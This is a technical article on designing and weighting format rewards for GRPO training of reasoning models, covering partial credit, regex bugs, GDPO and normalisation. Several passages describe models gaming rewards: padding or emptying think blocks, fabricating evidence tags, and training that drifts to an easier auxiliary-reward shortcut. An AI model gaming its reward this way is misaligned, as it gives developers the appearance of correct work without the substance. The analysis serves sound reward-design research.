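The case in the last row is the most serious because further training on this reward would not correct it. In the other rows, the reward still gives an incentive to finish the structure, but a smaller one than all-or-nothing scoring would. A response with three tags gains 0.25 by adding the fourth, instead of a full point.

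GRPO removes some of this gradation when it divides by the standard deviation. If all eight responses in a group have the same accuracy reward and seven have the complete layout, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether it scores 0.75 for omitting one tag or 0 for omitting all four. Partial credit affects the update only when a group contains at least three different total rewards, or when training skips the division.

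*One RL to See Them All* deals with a similar trade-off in its accuracy reward for locating objects, which measures how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. A low threshold gives nearly the same reward to many rough guesses, while a very high one gives almost no reward early in training, so the paper raises the threshold in three stages. By analogy, a developer could start by giving credit for each tag and switch to the complete check once most responses contain all four tags, though the paper doesn't try this for format.

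### Rules for particular failures

For some tasks, the format check must restrict which tags the model may write. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to check claims by searching for evidence. The model writes a plan, search queries, reasoning and an answer, each in its own tags. The search results come back in information tags, as with the search agents discussed earlier. The format check forbids the model from writing information tags itself, because it could use them to invent evidence and then cite it.

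The check by He and colleagues uses an information tag's position to infer whether the model wrote it. The software adds an information block directly after each search, so the check treats an information tag anywhere else as the model's own. One such tag, or any undeclared tag, reduces the format reward from 1 to 0. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense here, since a response with invented evidence shouldn't earn credit for its other tags. However, the software has a record of which tokens it inserted, so a check could use that record instead of inferring authorship from position.

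*Structure Over Scale* adds and subtracts points for separate features of a response. Its authors describe the rules as penalties for degeneration, including empty reasoning:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| A closing think tag | +0.375 |
| Some content after the reasoning | +0.375 |
| A simulated user turn | −0.75 |
| Nothing inside the think tags | −0.6 |
| Too much repetition | −0.5 |
| Missing or unclosed tags | −0.3 |

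These rules detect an empty think block but still reward adding one. The response earns 0.375 for closing the block and 0.375 for the answer that follows, then loses 0.6 because the block is empty, for a total of 0.15. A response with no tags would presumably score −0.3, so a model still gains 0.45 by adding an empty pair. One word between the tags avoids the deduction and raises the score to 0.75, the same as for a full page of working.

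The gap between 0.15 and 0.75 discourages literally empty blocks, particularly because *Structure Over Scale* trains on raw scores without dividing by the standard deviation. A deduction larger than 0.75 would have given the empty block a negative score. The experiments compare ways of updating a model's weights and hold the reward fixed, so they don't show whether the rule changed what the models wrote.

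### Minimum length and repetition

A single word can satisfy a non-emptiness rule, so a stricter check could set a minimum length. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters. That rule would reject the copied placeholder from the first table, which has 22 characters between its think tags, but it would also reject the good response, because "Subtracting 3 gives 2x = 4, so x = 2" has only 36. A threshold of 30 would separate these two, but no single threshold suits both this equation and a competition problem.

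A model can meet any length threshold by padding its response. For example, sample code in the documentation for Swift, a training library from ModelScope, gives a reward of 1.0 to any response longer than 1,024 characters. The sample is there to show how to write a reward function, but a developer who used it in training would be rewarding length alone.

Repetition rules catch the simplest padding, usually by counting how many short word sequences occur more than once. An output that repeats "reasoning process here" five times passes the 100-character rule, but 10 of its 13 three-word sequences are repeats. Swift includes a built-in repetition reward.

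A model can pass both rules by copying the question into the think block or by writing a paragraph of general remarks about working carefully. Measuring overlap with the prompt, as suggested earlier for logging, would catch the copied question but not the remarks. Repetition rules can also penalise real work. Going through the cases of a knights-and-knaves puzzle produces nearly the same sentence for each case, so the repetition threshold has to be loose enough to allow that.

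A minimum length works better as a condition for earning the format reward than as a source of extra points, because a model that has met the condition earns nothing more by padding its response. Excessive length needs a separate rule. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a function that penalises overlong responses but does not reward shorter ones, so the model has no incentive to cut reasoning that already fits within the limit.

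There is weak evidence, from one small model, against adding many such terms. In a bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta compared three reward structures of increasing complexity on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The simplest, which rewarded only accuracy and format, did best, scoring 48.4% on grade-school problems. Each extra rule also gives the developer another threshold to tune and creates another way for good responses to be rejected.

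### Faults that make the check useless

A well-designed check can still fail if it receives different text from what the developer expected. Members of Hugging Face's Open-R1 project noticed that Qwen and Llama models learned their format almost immediately, while models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) did not. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun explained that the cause was the chat template, which wraps a conversation in markers before the model reads it.

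DeepSeek's template ends the prompt with an opening think tag, so the model's output contains the reasoning and the closing tag but no opening tag. Because Open-R1 applied its format check only to the output, correctly structured responses failed. The check also required answer tags, which the distilled models don't normally write unless prompted to.

A format check that fails every response has no effect on training under GRPO. The model keeps learning from the accuracy reward, so the only sign of the fault is a flat format reward curve.

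A later post in the thread repairs the check by adding the opening tag to each output before matching. A setting in the new pattern lets the end of the pattern match at the end of any line, so a response passes if a line break follows the closing think tag, whatever comes later, but fails if the answer starts on the same line as that tag. The repaired check also no longer requires answer tags, and it accepts an empty think block.

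PyTorch's reinforcement learning library includes a similar repair, which adds the opening tag only if it is missing. The library also removes the end-of-turn marker before it parses the tags. If that marker stays in the text, a pattern that requires the response to end with a closing answer tag will reject every correctly formatted response.

Line breaks cause a subtler fault. In Python's regular expressions, a dot matches any character except a line break unless the programmer sets a flag. Brown's script originally lacked the flag, so its patterns couldn't match reasoning that ran over several lines. Brown fixed this after a reader pointed it out in the comments. Hugging Face's *Practical Exercise*, a course page with the same reward functions, omits the flag.

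No response can earn both rewards on that page, because the strict pattern requires a line break right after the opening reasoning tag and the relaxed one can't match if there is a line break anywhere in the reasoning. Reasoning of two or more lines earns neither reward. A single line of reasoning in the layout the prompt asks for earns 0.5 from the strict pattern. This is worse than a check that always fails, because the reward varies between responses and pushes the model towards one-line reasoning.

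The tag-counting function, which appears in both the script and the course, has a similar bug in how it handles the end of the response. It is meant to deduct 0.001 for each character after the closing answer tag, which it finds by splitting the text at a closing tag followed by a line break. If the response ends right at the tag, with no line break, the text isn't split and the function deducts for every character in the response. A well-formatted response of 600 characters then scores about −0.1 instead of 0.5.

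The strict pattern also requires the final line break, so a response that omits it loses another 0.5 points. The total loss is about 1.1 points, when a correct answer earns 2. Among responses without the line break, those with longer reasoning also lose more, which nobody intended.

Developers can catch most of these faults before training by passing a few known responses through the real chat template and the real check. The responses in the first table would do, along with versions that have multi-line reasoning and no final line break. The test needs to start from tokens rather than text typed into a test file, because the template faults arise when the software assembles and converts the tokens.

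A format reward that stays at zero doesn't always mean the check is broken. In the Open-R1 thread, another member trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct with and without a warm-up, a period in which the size of the updates rises gradually. With the warm-up, the model learned both the task and the format. Without it, accuracy rose faster but the format reward stayed at zero. The run with the warm-up earned the reward, so the check could evidently be passed. Without the warm-up, the model probably moved away from the format before it had produced enough correctly formatted answers to reinforce.

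A format reward that levels off just below its maximum is harder to interpret. In a forum post titled *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user reports that the format reward rose quickly and then stayed at about 0.96. The user suspects that once all the responses in a group pass, the penalty for drifting from the reference model pulls the model back toward the reference model's formatting. This is plausible because, with four responses per prompt, all four would pass in about 85% of groups, which would then give no format signal. But a check that wrongly rejected 4% of good responses would produce the same curve, so the user would need to read the failed responses to distinguish the two explanations.

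### What a string test cannot establish

Even a perfect format check shows only that certain text is present, not that the text between the think tags produced the answer. A model could produce an answer without using the reasoning it writes, or write a correct derivation and then give a different answer.

A developer might require the final answer to appear in the reasoning. For 2x + 3 = 7, that rule accepts "Subtracting 3 gives 2x = 4, so x = 2", but it also accepts "The number 2 is even". Another string rule could exclude that sentence, but other irrelevant sentences would still pass. Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning requires an experiment on the model, such as replacing the reasoning with text from another problem and checking whether the answer changes. This takes extra sampling for each response, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the problem was easy.

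One alternative to rewarding the layout is to supply the opening think tag at the start of the response, as DeepSeek's template does. According to the Open-R1 thread, fine-tuned models often fall back into their earlier format without it. Supplying the tag ensures that the response begins in the right place, but the model still has to close the block.

Constrained decoding goes further by blocking any token that would break the required structure, so every finished response has the right tags in the right order. Differences in tags then no longer affect the advantages within a group. In training, the software must apply the same restrictions when it calculates token probabilities, or the update will treat forced tokens as if they had been sampled without restrictions. Both methods must also stay in place after training, whereas a model that has learned the format can write the tags from an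 ordinary prompt.

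## How large should the format reward be?

DeepSeek-AI gave format and accuracy the same weight, but many later developers gave format less. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a well-formatted response. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to operate websites and phone apps, weights the format score at 0.1 and the accuracy score at 0.9. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large format reward for open-ended requests, giving 1 for a valid final-answer format plus a quality score between 0 and 1.

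These recipes use different scales, so their weights can't be compared directly. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same factor has no effect. The number to compare is therefore the reward gap between passing and failing the format check, divided by the gap between a correct and a wrong answer. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with search agents, for example, a format weight of 0.4 left 0.6 for a correct answer, so the ratio was 0.67.

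### Published weights

| Recipe | Format score | Correctness score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| *Ring-Zero* | Same weight as accuracy | Same weight as format | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 or 0 | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, composite check | Gap of 7 | Gap of 8 | 0.88 |
| *Structure Over Scale* | At most 0.75, with deductions | 1 or 0 | 0.75 for the bonus alone |
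| Jin and colleagues, 7B models | 0.4 or 0 | 0.6 or 0 | 0.67 |
| *Logic-RL* | 1 or −1 | 2 or −1.5 | 0.57 |
| Jin and colleagues, 3B and 14B models | 0.2 or 0 | 0.8 or 0 | 0.25 |
| Zeng and colleagues at Tencent | 0.5 or 0 | 1 or −1 | 0.25 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.1 or 0 | 0.9 or 0 | 0.11 |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.1 |

Jin and colleagues chose their weights by comparing training runs. The other developers state a value, and some give a reason. Yang and colleagues chose 0.1 to keep the reward focused on whether the agent takes the correct action. *Structure Over Scale* keeps the maximum format bonus below the accuracy reward, which is meant to prevent reward hacking.

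That cap doesn't always keep correct answers ahead of wrong ones, because the format score can also be negative. A correct boxed answer with no tags would presumably lose 0.3 for the missing tags and total 0.7, while a wrong answer in the perfect layout totals 0.75. A correct, tagged response that contains a simulated user turn and too much repetition totals only 0.5. To guarantee that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, a developer has to keep the gap between the highest and lowest possible format scores below 1.

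### Two groups of eight responses

Let $w$ be the format reward when a correct answer is worth 1. Suppose that a model writes eight responses to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and two have the right format. The rewards are $w$, $w$ and six zeros, with a mean of $0.25w$ and a standard deviation of about $0.433w$. The advantages of the formatted and unformatted responses are then

$$\frac{w - 0.25w}{0.433w} \approx 1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - 0.25w}{0.433w} \approx -0.58$$

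The weight cancels, so a format reward of 0.01 produces the same update as a format reward of 1.

The same cancellation happens whenever the responses differ only in format. If a fraction $p$ of them passes the format check, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a pass and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. These depend on $p$ but not on the size of the format reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same dependence on the success rate for binary rewards.

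In practice, developers add a small smoothing term to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Shen and colleagues use one millionth, which is far too small to affect this result at any realistic weight. With a much larger term, the weight would again have some effect on the advantage. For example, if 0.1 were added to the standard deviation, the formatted responses would have an advantage of 1.41 at $w = 1$ and 0.52 at $w = 0.1$.

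Now suppose that one of the eight responses is correct but unformatted, four are wrong but formatted, and three are wrong and unformatted. The rewards are 1 for the correct response, $w$ for each of the four, and 0 for the rest. This time the weight matters a great deal:

| Weight | Correct, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
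| 0.1 | 2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 |

With equal weights, GRPO reinforces the four wrong but correctly formatted answers as much as the correct one. With a format weight of $w = 0.5$, it still reinforces them, but much less than the correct answer. In this group, they have a negative advantage only when $w$ is below 0.25. At $w = 0.1$, GRPO makes only the correct answer more likely.

### When a small weight protects correctness

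If the responses in a group are all wrong or all correct, the format reward determines the whole update at any positive weight. A small weight therefore helps only when the accuracy reward varies within the group.

Groups without a correct answer can be very common at the start of zero RL. If a base model solves 2% of its attempts and formats 20% of its responses, independently of each other, about 85% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. Most of those groups contain both formatted and unformatted responses, so format alone determines the update in about 71% of all groups. Lowering the format reward's weight from 1 to 0.1 has no effect on these groups, and can affect only the 15% of groups with at least one correct answer.

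The choice of training problems can therefore matter more than the choice of weight. Ding and colleagues kept only problems that their model had solved in 25% to 50% of its attempts. At those rates, between 0.4% and 10% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, so a bonus of 0.1 would nearly always compete with a difference in accuracy. The real share was probably higher early in training, because the selected problems had average response lengths above the training limit of 8,192 tokens. Many attempts that succeeded during selection might therefore have been cut off in training.

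A strict extractor can also remove the protection. In the second group above, an extractor that can't read unformatted answers gives the correct response a reward of 0. The four formatted responses then get $w$ and the other four get 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any $w > 0$. GRPO therefore makes the correct solution less likely, however small the format reward is.

Yang and colleagues' agents have a related problem. Several actions may be reasonable on the same screen, but only the one a demonstrator took earns the accuracy reward. A group in which no response earns that reward may therefore still include good actions. If the responses in that group differ in format, GRPO will favour the formatted ones at full strength, even though format has a weight of only 0.1. Yang and colleagues first fine-tune their models on examples in the required format, which should make such differences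 uncommon.

### Training without the standard deviation

A developer can make the weight matter in every group by omitting the division by the standard deviation. In the first group, where all eight responses are wrong, the advantages become $0.75w$ for the formatted responses and $-0.25w$ for the others. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.1 then makes the push towards the format ten times smaller.

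| Group and response | $w = 1$ | $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong: formatted | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| All wrong: unformatted | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| One correct: the correct, unformatted response | 0.375 | 0.825 |
| One correct: wrong, formatted | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| One correct: wrong, unformatted | −0.625 | −0.175 |

With a weight of 0.1, the correct response in the second group gets an advantage 11 times as large as that of a formatted response in the first. With equal weights, it gets only half as much. *Structure Over Scale* uses raw scores in this way, so the size of its format bonus affects all its groups. The same format reward would behave differently in a library that divides by the standard deviation, so copying a weight from one recipe to another without checking this setting can change how strongly the model learns the format.

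The optimizer, which turns the advantages into changes in the model's parameters, may undo part of this effect. *Structure Over Scale* uses AdamW, which scales its steps according to the size of recent updates. If the responses within nearly every group in the early batches differ only in format, AdamW will tend to enlarge those small signals. A low weight on the format reward would then provide less protection early in training than the table suggests, and it would provide more once correct answers become common.

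### How small is too small?

A very small weight can fail to encourage the required format if the model solves more problems outside that format than inside it. In the second group, at a weight of 0.1, the only strongly reinforced response is unformatted, so the update as a whole favours unformatted responses despite the format reward.

The point at which this happens follows from the advantages. As before, $f$ is the fraction of the $G$ responses that are formatted, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the measured accuracies of the formatted and unformatted ones. The advantages of the formatted responses add up to

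$$\frac{G f(1-f)\,(w + a_1 - a_0)}{\mathrm{std}}$$

This sum roughly measures the push towards the format. It is positive only if $w > a_0 - a_1$. In the second group, none of the formatted responses is correct and one of the four unformatted responses is, so $w$ must exceed 0.25.

A developer can estimate the lower limit on the format reward's weight by sampling from the model before training. If a lenient extractor finds 40% of unformatted answers correct but only 30% of formatted ones, a weight below about 0.1 will often let the accuracy reward train the model to abandon the format. This estimate is rough because the gap varies between problems and GRPO rescales rewards separately for each group. The upper limit is 1, where a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a correct answer without the format.

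With a strict extractor, $a_0$ is zero and the format reward has no lower limit, because implicit format pressure already favours the format whenever some formatted answers are correct.

### A saturated format reward

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, argue that once a model has learned the format, the format reward can dominate the total reward and dilute the influence of accuracy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to identify types of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets from photographs, with separate rewards of 1 or 0 for format and accuracy, and observed that the format reward saturated early.

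The first part is true of the total, but the second doesn't follow under GRPO. Once all the responses in a group have the right format, they all get the same format reward, so the advantages are the same as they would be without it.

Shen and colleagues give an example of this. Their model wrote eight poems, all in a valid format, and each received 1 for format plus its quality score. The mean total was 1.498, so format supplied two thirds of the reward. The best poem had a quality score of 0.946, a total of 1.946 and an advantage of 1.40. Without the format reward, the mean would be 0.498, but the best poem's advantage would still be 1.40. Their formula for the standard deviation divides by seven instead of eight, but the format reward cancels either way.

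Dilution can occur earlier, while format still varies. Suppose that seven of eight responses have the right format, two of those seven are correct, and the unformatted response is wrong. Without a format reward, the advantages of a correct answer and a wrong one differ by 2.31. With equal weights for format and correctness, the unformatted response increases the spread of the rewards, which shrinks the difference between a correct and a wrong answer in the right format to 1.67, a loss of 28%. With a format weight of 0.1, the difference is 2.27, a loss of 2%. A smaller weight therefore reduces dilution in groups where the format reward has not yet saturated.

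As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose separate normalisation, which standardises each reward within the group before adding them. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points in six comparisons with ordinary GRPO. However, when every response in a group has the right format, the standardised format reward is zero, so both methods produce the same advantages. The improvement must therefore come from groups in which format still varied, or from chance differences between runs, so it isn't evidence that a saturated format reward dilutes accuracy.

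### Bonuses and penalties

A developer can pay for the right format or deduct points for the wrong one. If the deduction is simply added to the accuracy reward, both choices train the model in the same way. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $m$ be 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. The penalty version gives

$$c - w(1-m) = (c + wm) - w$$

The penalty version is the bonus version minus a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean. In the second group of eight, a penalty of 0.1 produces rewards of 0.9, 0 and −0.1 instead of 1, 0.1 and 0, but the advantages are still 2.62, −0.24 and −0.56. The two versions also produce matching advantages if the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

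The two versions can have different effects if the software changes the rewards before GRPO uses them. If it replaces negative totals with zero, for instance, the penalty version gives wrong answers the same reward whether or not they follow the format. The penalty then affects only correct answers, so it gives the model no reward for learning the format on problems it can't solve.

A penalty that replaces the accuracy reward works differently from one added to it. Under SimpleRL-Zoo's strict rule, a format violation lowered the reward by 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a wrong one, so adding a constant to every reward cannot turn the penalty into a bonus. In the second group, this rule would give the correct response an advantage of −1, compared with 2.62 under an added penalty of 0.1.

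A report that mentions only "a penalty of −1" is therefore ambiguous. If the −1 is added to the accuracy reward, a correct but unformatted answer scores the same as a wrong but formatted one. If it replaces the reward, the correct answer scores lower. Developers comparing recipes should also look at the gap between the rewards for passing and failing. Sanyal and colleagues, for example, gave harder formats four times the reward, but the penalties made the difference in incentive much smaller.

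### Experiments that vary the weight

Jin and colleagues' comparison of four format weights is the most direct evidence on how large the format reward should be. The best weight did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Chance differences between runs could produce this pattern if the weight had little effect within the range they tested. Their choices show that ratios between 0.25 and 0.67 can work in search agents, but not which value is best for other tasks.

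Experiments with other auxiliary rewards suggest caution about large weights. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) combined the reward for a correct outcome with a dense reward, which gives credit to separate parts of a response. It compared weights of 0.5 and 5 for the dense reward, with two runs at each weight. In one pair, the high-weight run fell from a peak accuracy of 27% to 15.5%, while the low-weight run gained 7 points. The other high-weight run lost 10 points. Throughout the decline, the dense reward continued to agree with the reference used to judge its quality.

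This matters for format rewards because developers often assume a reward term is safe if it encourages sensible behavior. The dense reward did that, yet accuracy still fell when its weight was high. However, a weight of 5 is far above any ratio in the table of published recipes, and a dense reward can keep distinguishing between responses long after a format check would have accepted all of them. The losses also varied between runs, including in experiments with a larger 7B model, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a high weight is safe.

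*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that one safe weight exists. For GRPO with a weighted sum of a primary and an auxiliary reward, it calculates how large the auxiliary weight can be before training favors the auxiliary reward over the primary one. In its theoretical model, the auxiliary reward can safely have up to 88% of the primary reward's weight for some prompts but only 59% for others, and for some prompts no positive weight is safe. A training set that mixes all three kinds of prompt therefore has no single safe weight.

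In the paper's experiments, the weight likewise affected when the auxiliary reward began to dominate but not the final outcome. One reason to expect the same of format rewards is that a smaller weight gives correct answers more influence in groups that contain some, but leaves the update unchanged in groups that contain none. A model that rarely solves the problems can therefore still learn to produce formatted wrong answers, perhaps after a delay. Applying the paper's result to format rewards is an inference, since its analysis concerns auxiliary rewards in general.

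### Reducing the weight during training

A developer might start with a large format reward and reduce it once the model has learned the format. The large starting value helps less when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In groups without a correct answer, where a format reward is most needed early in training, the model then learns the format no faster with a weight of 1 than with a weight of 0.1.

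Reducing the weight later mainly helps correct answers that break the format. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct, and one of those two is the only response that lacks the format. With equal weights, this response has an advantage of −0.38, the same as a formatted wrong answer. With a format weight of 0.1, its advantage is +1.61, close to the +1.85 of the correct response that followed the format, so training reinforces the solution despite its formatting mistake.

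A developer who still needs the format should keep the weight at a small positive value rather than reduce it to zero. If all eight answers are correct and one lacks the format, that response has an advantage of −2.65 at any positive weight, even 0.01. At zero, a strict extractor would still discourage the mistake through the accuracy reward. With a lenient extractor, all the rewards would be equal and nothing would correct it. The model could then lose the format, as the 0.5B model did when trained on lenient accuracy alone.

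Scheduling the format weight has more effect when training omits division by the group's standard deviation. A large weight then speeds up format learning in groups where every answer is wrong, and reducing it weakens the training signal for format in every group where format still varies. The developer has to time the reduction more carefully, because lowering the weight before the model has learned the format may leave too little signal to finish learning it.

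Some methods adjust reward weights automatically during training. Shen and colleagues compared, on open-ended requests, three methods that adjust the weights of several quality criteria. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SAW averaged 57.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO, 53.0 for POW3R and 52.2 for AMRP. With an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, all three did worse than ordinary GRPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because ordinary GRPO used one overall quality score instead of separate criteria. All three methods also kept the format reward at 1, so these results give little guidance on whether changing it during training would help.

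## Should the format reward be added, normalised separately or made conditional?

Most published recipes add the format reward to the accuracy reward and then standardise the total. A developer can instead standardise the two rewards separately before adding them, or let one reward count only when the response has earned the other. These choices can change which responses training favours even if the reward weights stay the same.

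Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem. A correct answer and the required format are each worth 1, and the extractor can read an answer with or without that format. The table shows the advantage of each kind of response under four rules.

| Response | Number | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add | Format counts only if correct | Correctness counts only if formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
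| Correct, formatted | 1 | +1.88 | +2.51 | +2.33 | +1.89 |
| Correct, unformatted | 1 | +0.21 | +0.44 | +0.90 | −1.13 |
| Wrong, formatted | 4 | +0.21 | +0.20 | −0.54 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 2 | −1.46 | −1.87 | −0.54 | −1.13 |

Adding the rewards before normalising gives the correct, unformatted answer the same score as the wrong, formatted ones. Normalising them separately puts it slightly ahead, because the reward that varies less within the group gets more influence. Here that is correctness, with two successes in eight responses against five for format. If five responses were correct and two were formatted, the wrong, formatted answers would come out ahead. The two conditional rules don't depend on these counts. One treats all wrong answers alike, and the other treats a correct answer without the format as a complete failure.

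### How GDPO combines rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that adding first throws away information. Their simplest example has two responses and two rewards, each 1 or 0. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, GRPO gives exactly the same advantages, although the gap between the responses is twice as large. GDPO, or Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses and makes the advantages a little smaller than in the other examples here.)

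Let $c_i$ be the accuracy reward of response $i$, $m_i$ its format reward and $w$ the format weight. GDPO first computes

$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)} + w\,\frac{m_i - \mathrm{mean}(m)}{\mathrm{std}(m)}$$

within each group. It then standardises these sums again across the whole batch of problems, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards. Without this second step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

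GDPO restores some of the format weight's effect by multiplying by the weight $w$ after standardising. In a group where every answer is wrong, ordinary GRPO cancels the weight. If two of eight wrong answers have the format, GRPO gives each of the two 1.73, while GDPO gives each $1.73w$. GDPO's batch step then divides every group's values by the same number, so that group's signal stays small compared with groups that contain correct answers. The weight cancels again only if the whole batch has no differences in accuracy. If a developer multiplies the format reward by $w$ before standardising, the division removes the weight in every group.

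GDPO doesn't recover every difference between responses that is lost when the rewards are added first. With equal weights, it gives no learning signal for a group of three responses whose totals are all 1, such as when the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, although Liu and colleagues say that it does. Each response has exactly one of the two rewards, so the standardised scores for one reward are the negatives of the scores for the other, and they cancel. *Multi-Reward Hacking* proves that the same cancellation occurs in groups of any size. So if half the responses are correct without tags and the other half are wrong with tags, neither method gives a learning signal unless the weights differ.

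### The tool-calling experiment

The most direct test of GDPO on format uses tool calls. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 instruct models on 4,000 examples that require choosing a tool and filling in its parameters. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference. Each run lasted 100 steps, with four responses per question. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public tool-calling benchmark.

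| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures with both models, and the comparison used five runs, more than most experiments on format rewards. The gains were modest, though, and the 3B model's format score improved by only 0.6 points.

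The two methods also gave format a different share of the training signal. The best tool call scored 6 points more than the worst, while the right format was worth 1 point. When Liu and colleagues added the two rewards before normalising, differences in correctness could easily outweigh differences in format. GDPO put both rewards on the same scale, which amounts to a larger format weight in any group where correctness scores varied widely. Liu and colleagues don't report a GRPO run with a larger format weight for this task, which would show how much of the improvement comes from that change alone.

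The difference in scale may also explain the 0%. Without division by the standard deviation, the format reward had a range of only 1, compared with 6 for correctness, and nothing enlarged the format signal in groups where correctness was nearly equal. The 0% is an average over five runs, so all five must have failed to learn the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the correctness reward rose about as high as it did with GDPO, which suggests that the format reward had too little influence rather than that training broke down generally. The benchmark also marked 29.26% of the tasks correct, so it could evidently read many tool calls that didn't follow the required structure.

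Separate normalisation also worked better in Zhu and colleagues' image-classification experiments. Both sets of results suggest that it can help when format still varies within many groups.

### The cost of a rare format failure

Separate normalisation gives rare events a large weight. If one response in eight lacks the format, its format term is about −2.65 (−2.47 with the sample standard deviation), and each of the others gets +0.38. Adding the rewards before normalising produces the same −2.65 when all the answers are equally correct, but under GDPO the penalty stays at −2.65 even when correctness varies.

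Take the earlier example in which two of eight responses are correct and one of those two is the only response without the format. With equal weights, the rules give:

| Response | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | +2.65 | +2.11 |
| Correct, unformatted | −0.38 | −0.91 |
| Wrong, formatted | −0.38 | −0.20 |

As before, adding the rewards before normalising gives the unformatted solution the same score as the wrong answers. Normalising the rewards separately ranks it below the wrong answers. The harsh penalty in SimpleRL-Zoo produced the same reversal, but here the developer has only given the two rewards equal weight.

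A smaller weight prevents the reversal. Under GDPO, a correct, unformatted answer outranks a wrong, formatted one in the same group only if

$$w < \frac{\mathrm{std}(m)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when half the responses are correct and only one lacks the format. Its value is then 0.66 for groups of eight, 0.48 for groups of 16 and 0.25 for groups of 64. When the rewards are added before normalisation, any weight below 1 is enough. A developer who switches to separate normalisation should therefore check the old weight against the group size before reusing it.

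Penalising rare format failures heavily can be useful for tool calls, where one malformed call can stop the whole task. But it is harmful if the format check occasionally rejects a good response, because that response would get the largest negative format term in its group. The problem would get worse as the model's real formatting mistakes became rarer.

### When the easier reward takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking* studies a more general danger, in which the total reward rises while the model gets worse at its main task. In the paper's analysis, a model can make a real attempt to earn the primary reward (such as one for a correct answer), take a shortcut that reliably earns the auxiliary reward (such as one for brevity), or do something that earns neither. Two probabilities describe the task. Compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and $\rho$ is the chance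 that a real attempt earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

| Behavior | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Shortcut | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The main theorem concerns symmetric rules, such as equal-weight addition, which give a response that earns only one of the two rewards the same total whichever one it is. If a symmetric rule gives more for one success than for none, and both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the shortcut certain, even if the model starts out making mostly real attempts. The shortcut and real attempts earn both rewards equally often. Otherwise, the shortcut always earns one reward, while a real attempt earns one only with probability $\rho$. The shortcut's average lead is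 therefore $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ times the value of a single reward.

Unequal weights can reverse that lead. If the primary reward has weight $w_P$ and the auxiliary reward $w_A$, a real attempt earns more on average when

$$\rho\,w_P > w_A, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{w_P}{w_A} > \frac{1}{\rho}$$

If real attempts earn the primary reward half the time, its weight must be more than twice that of the auxiliary reward, and if they earn it a tenth of the time, more than ten times. This threshold is exact for training without standard-deviation normalisation and approximate for GRPO. In the paper's calculations for GRPO with $\eta = 0.1$, the required ratio of primary to auxiliary weight was about 1.1 at a success rate of 0.9, 2.0 at 0.5 and 3.9 at 0.3.

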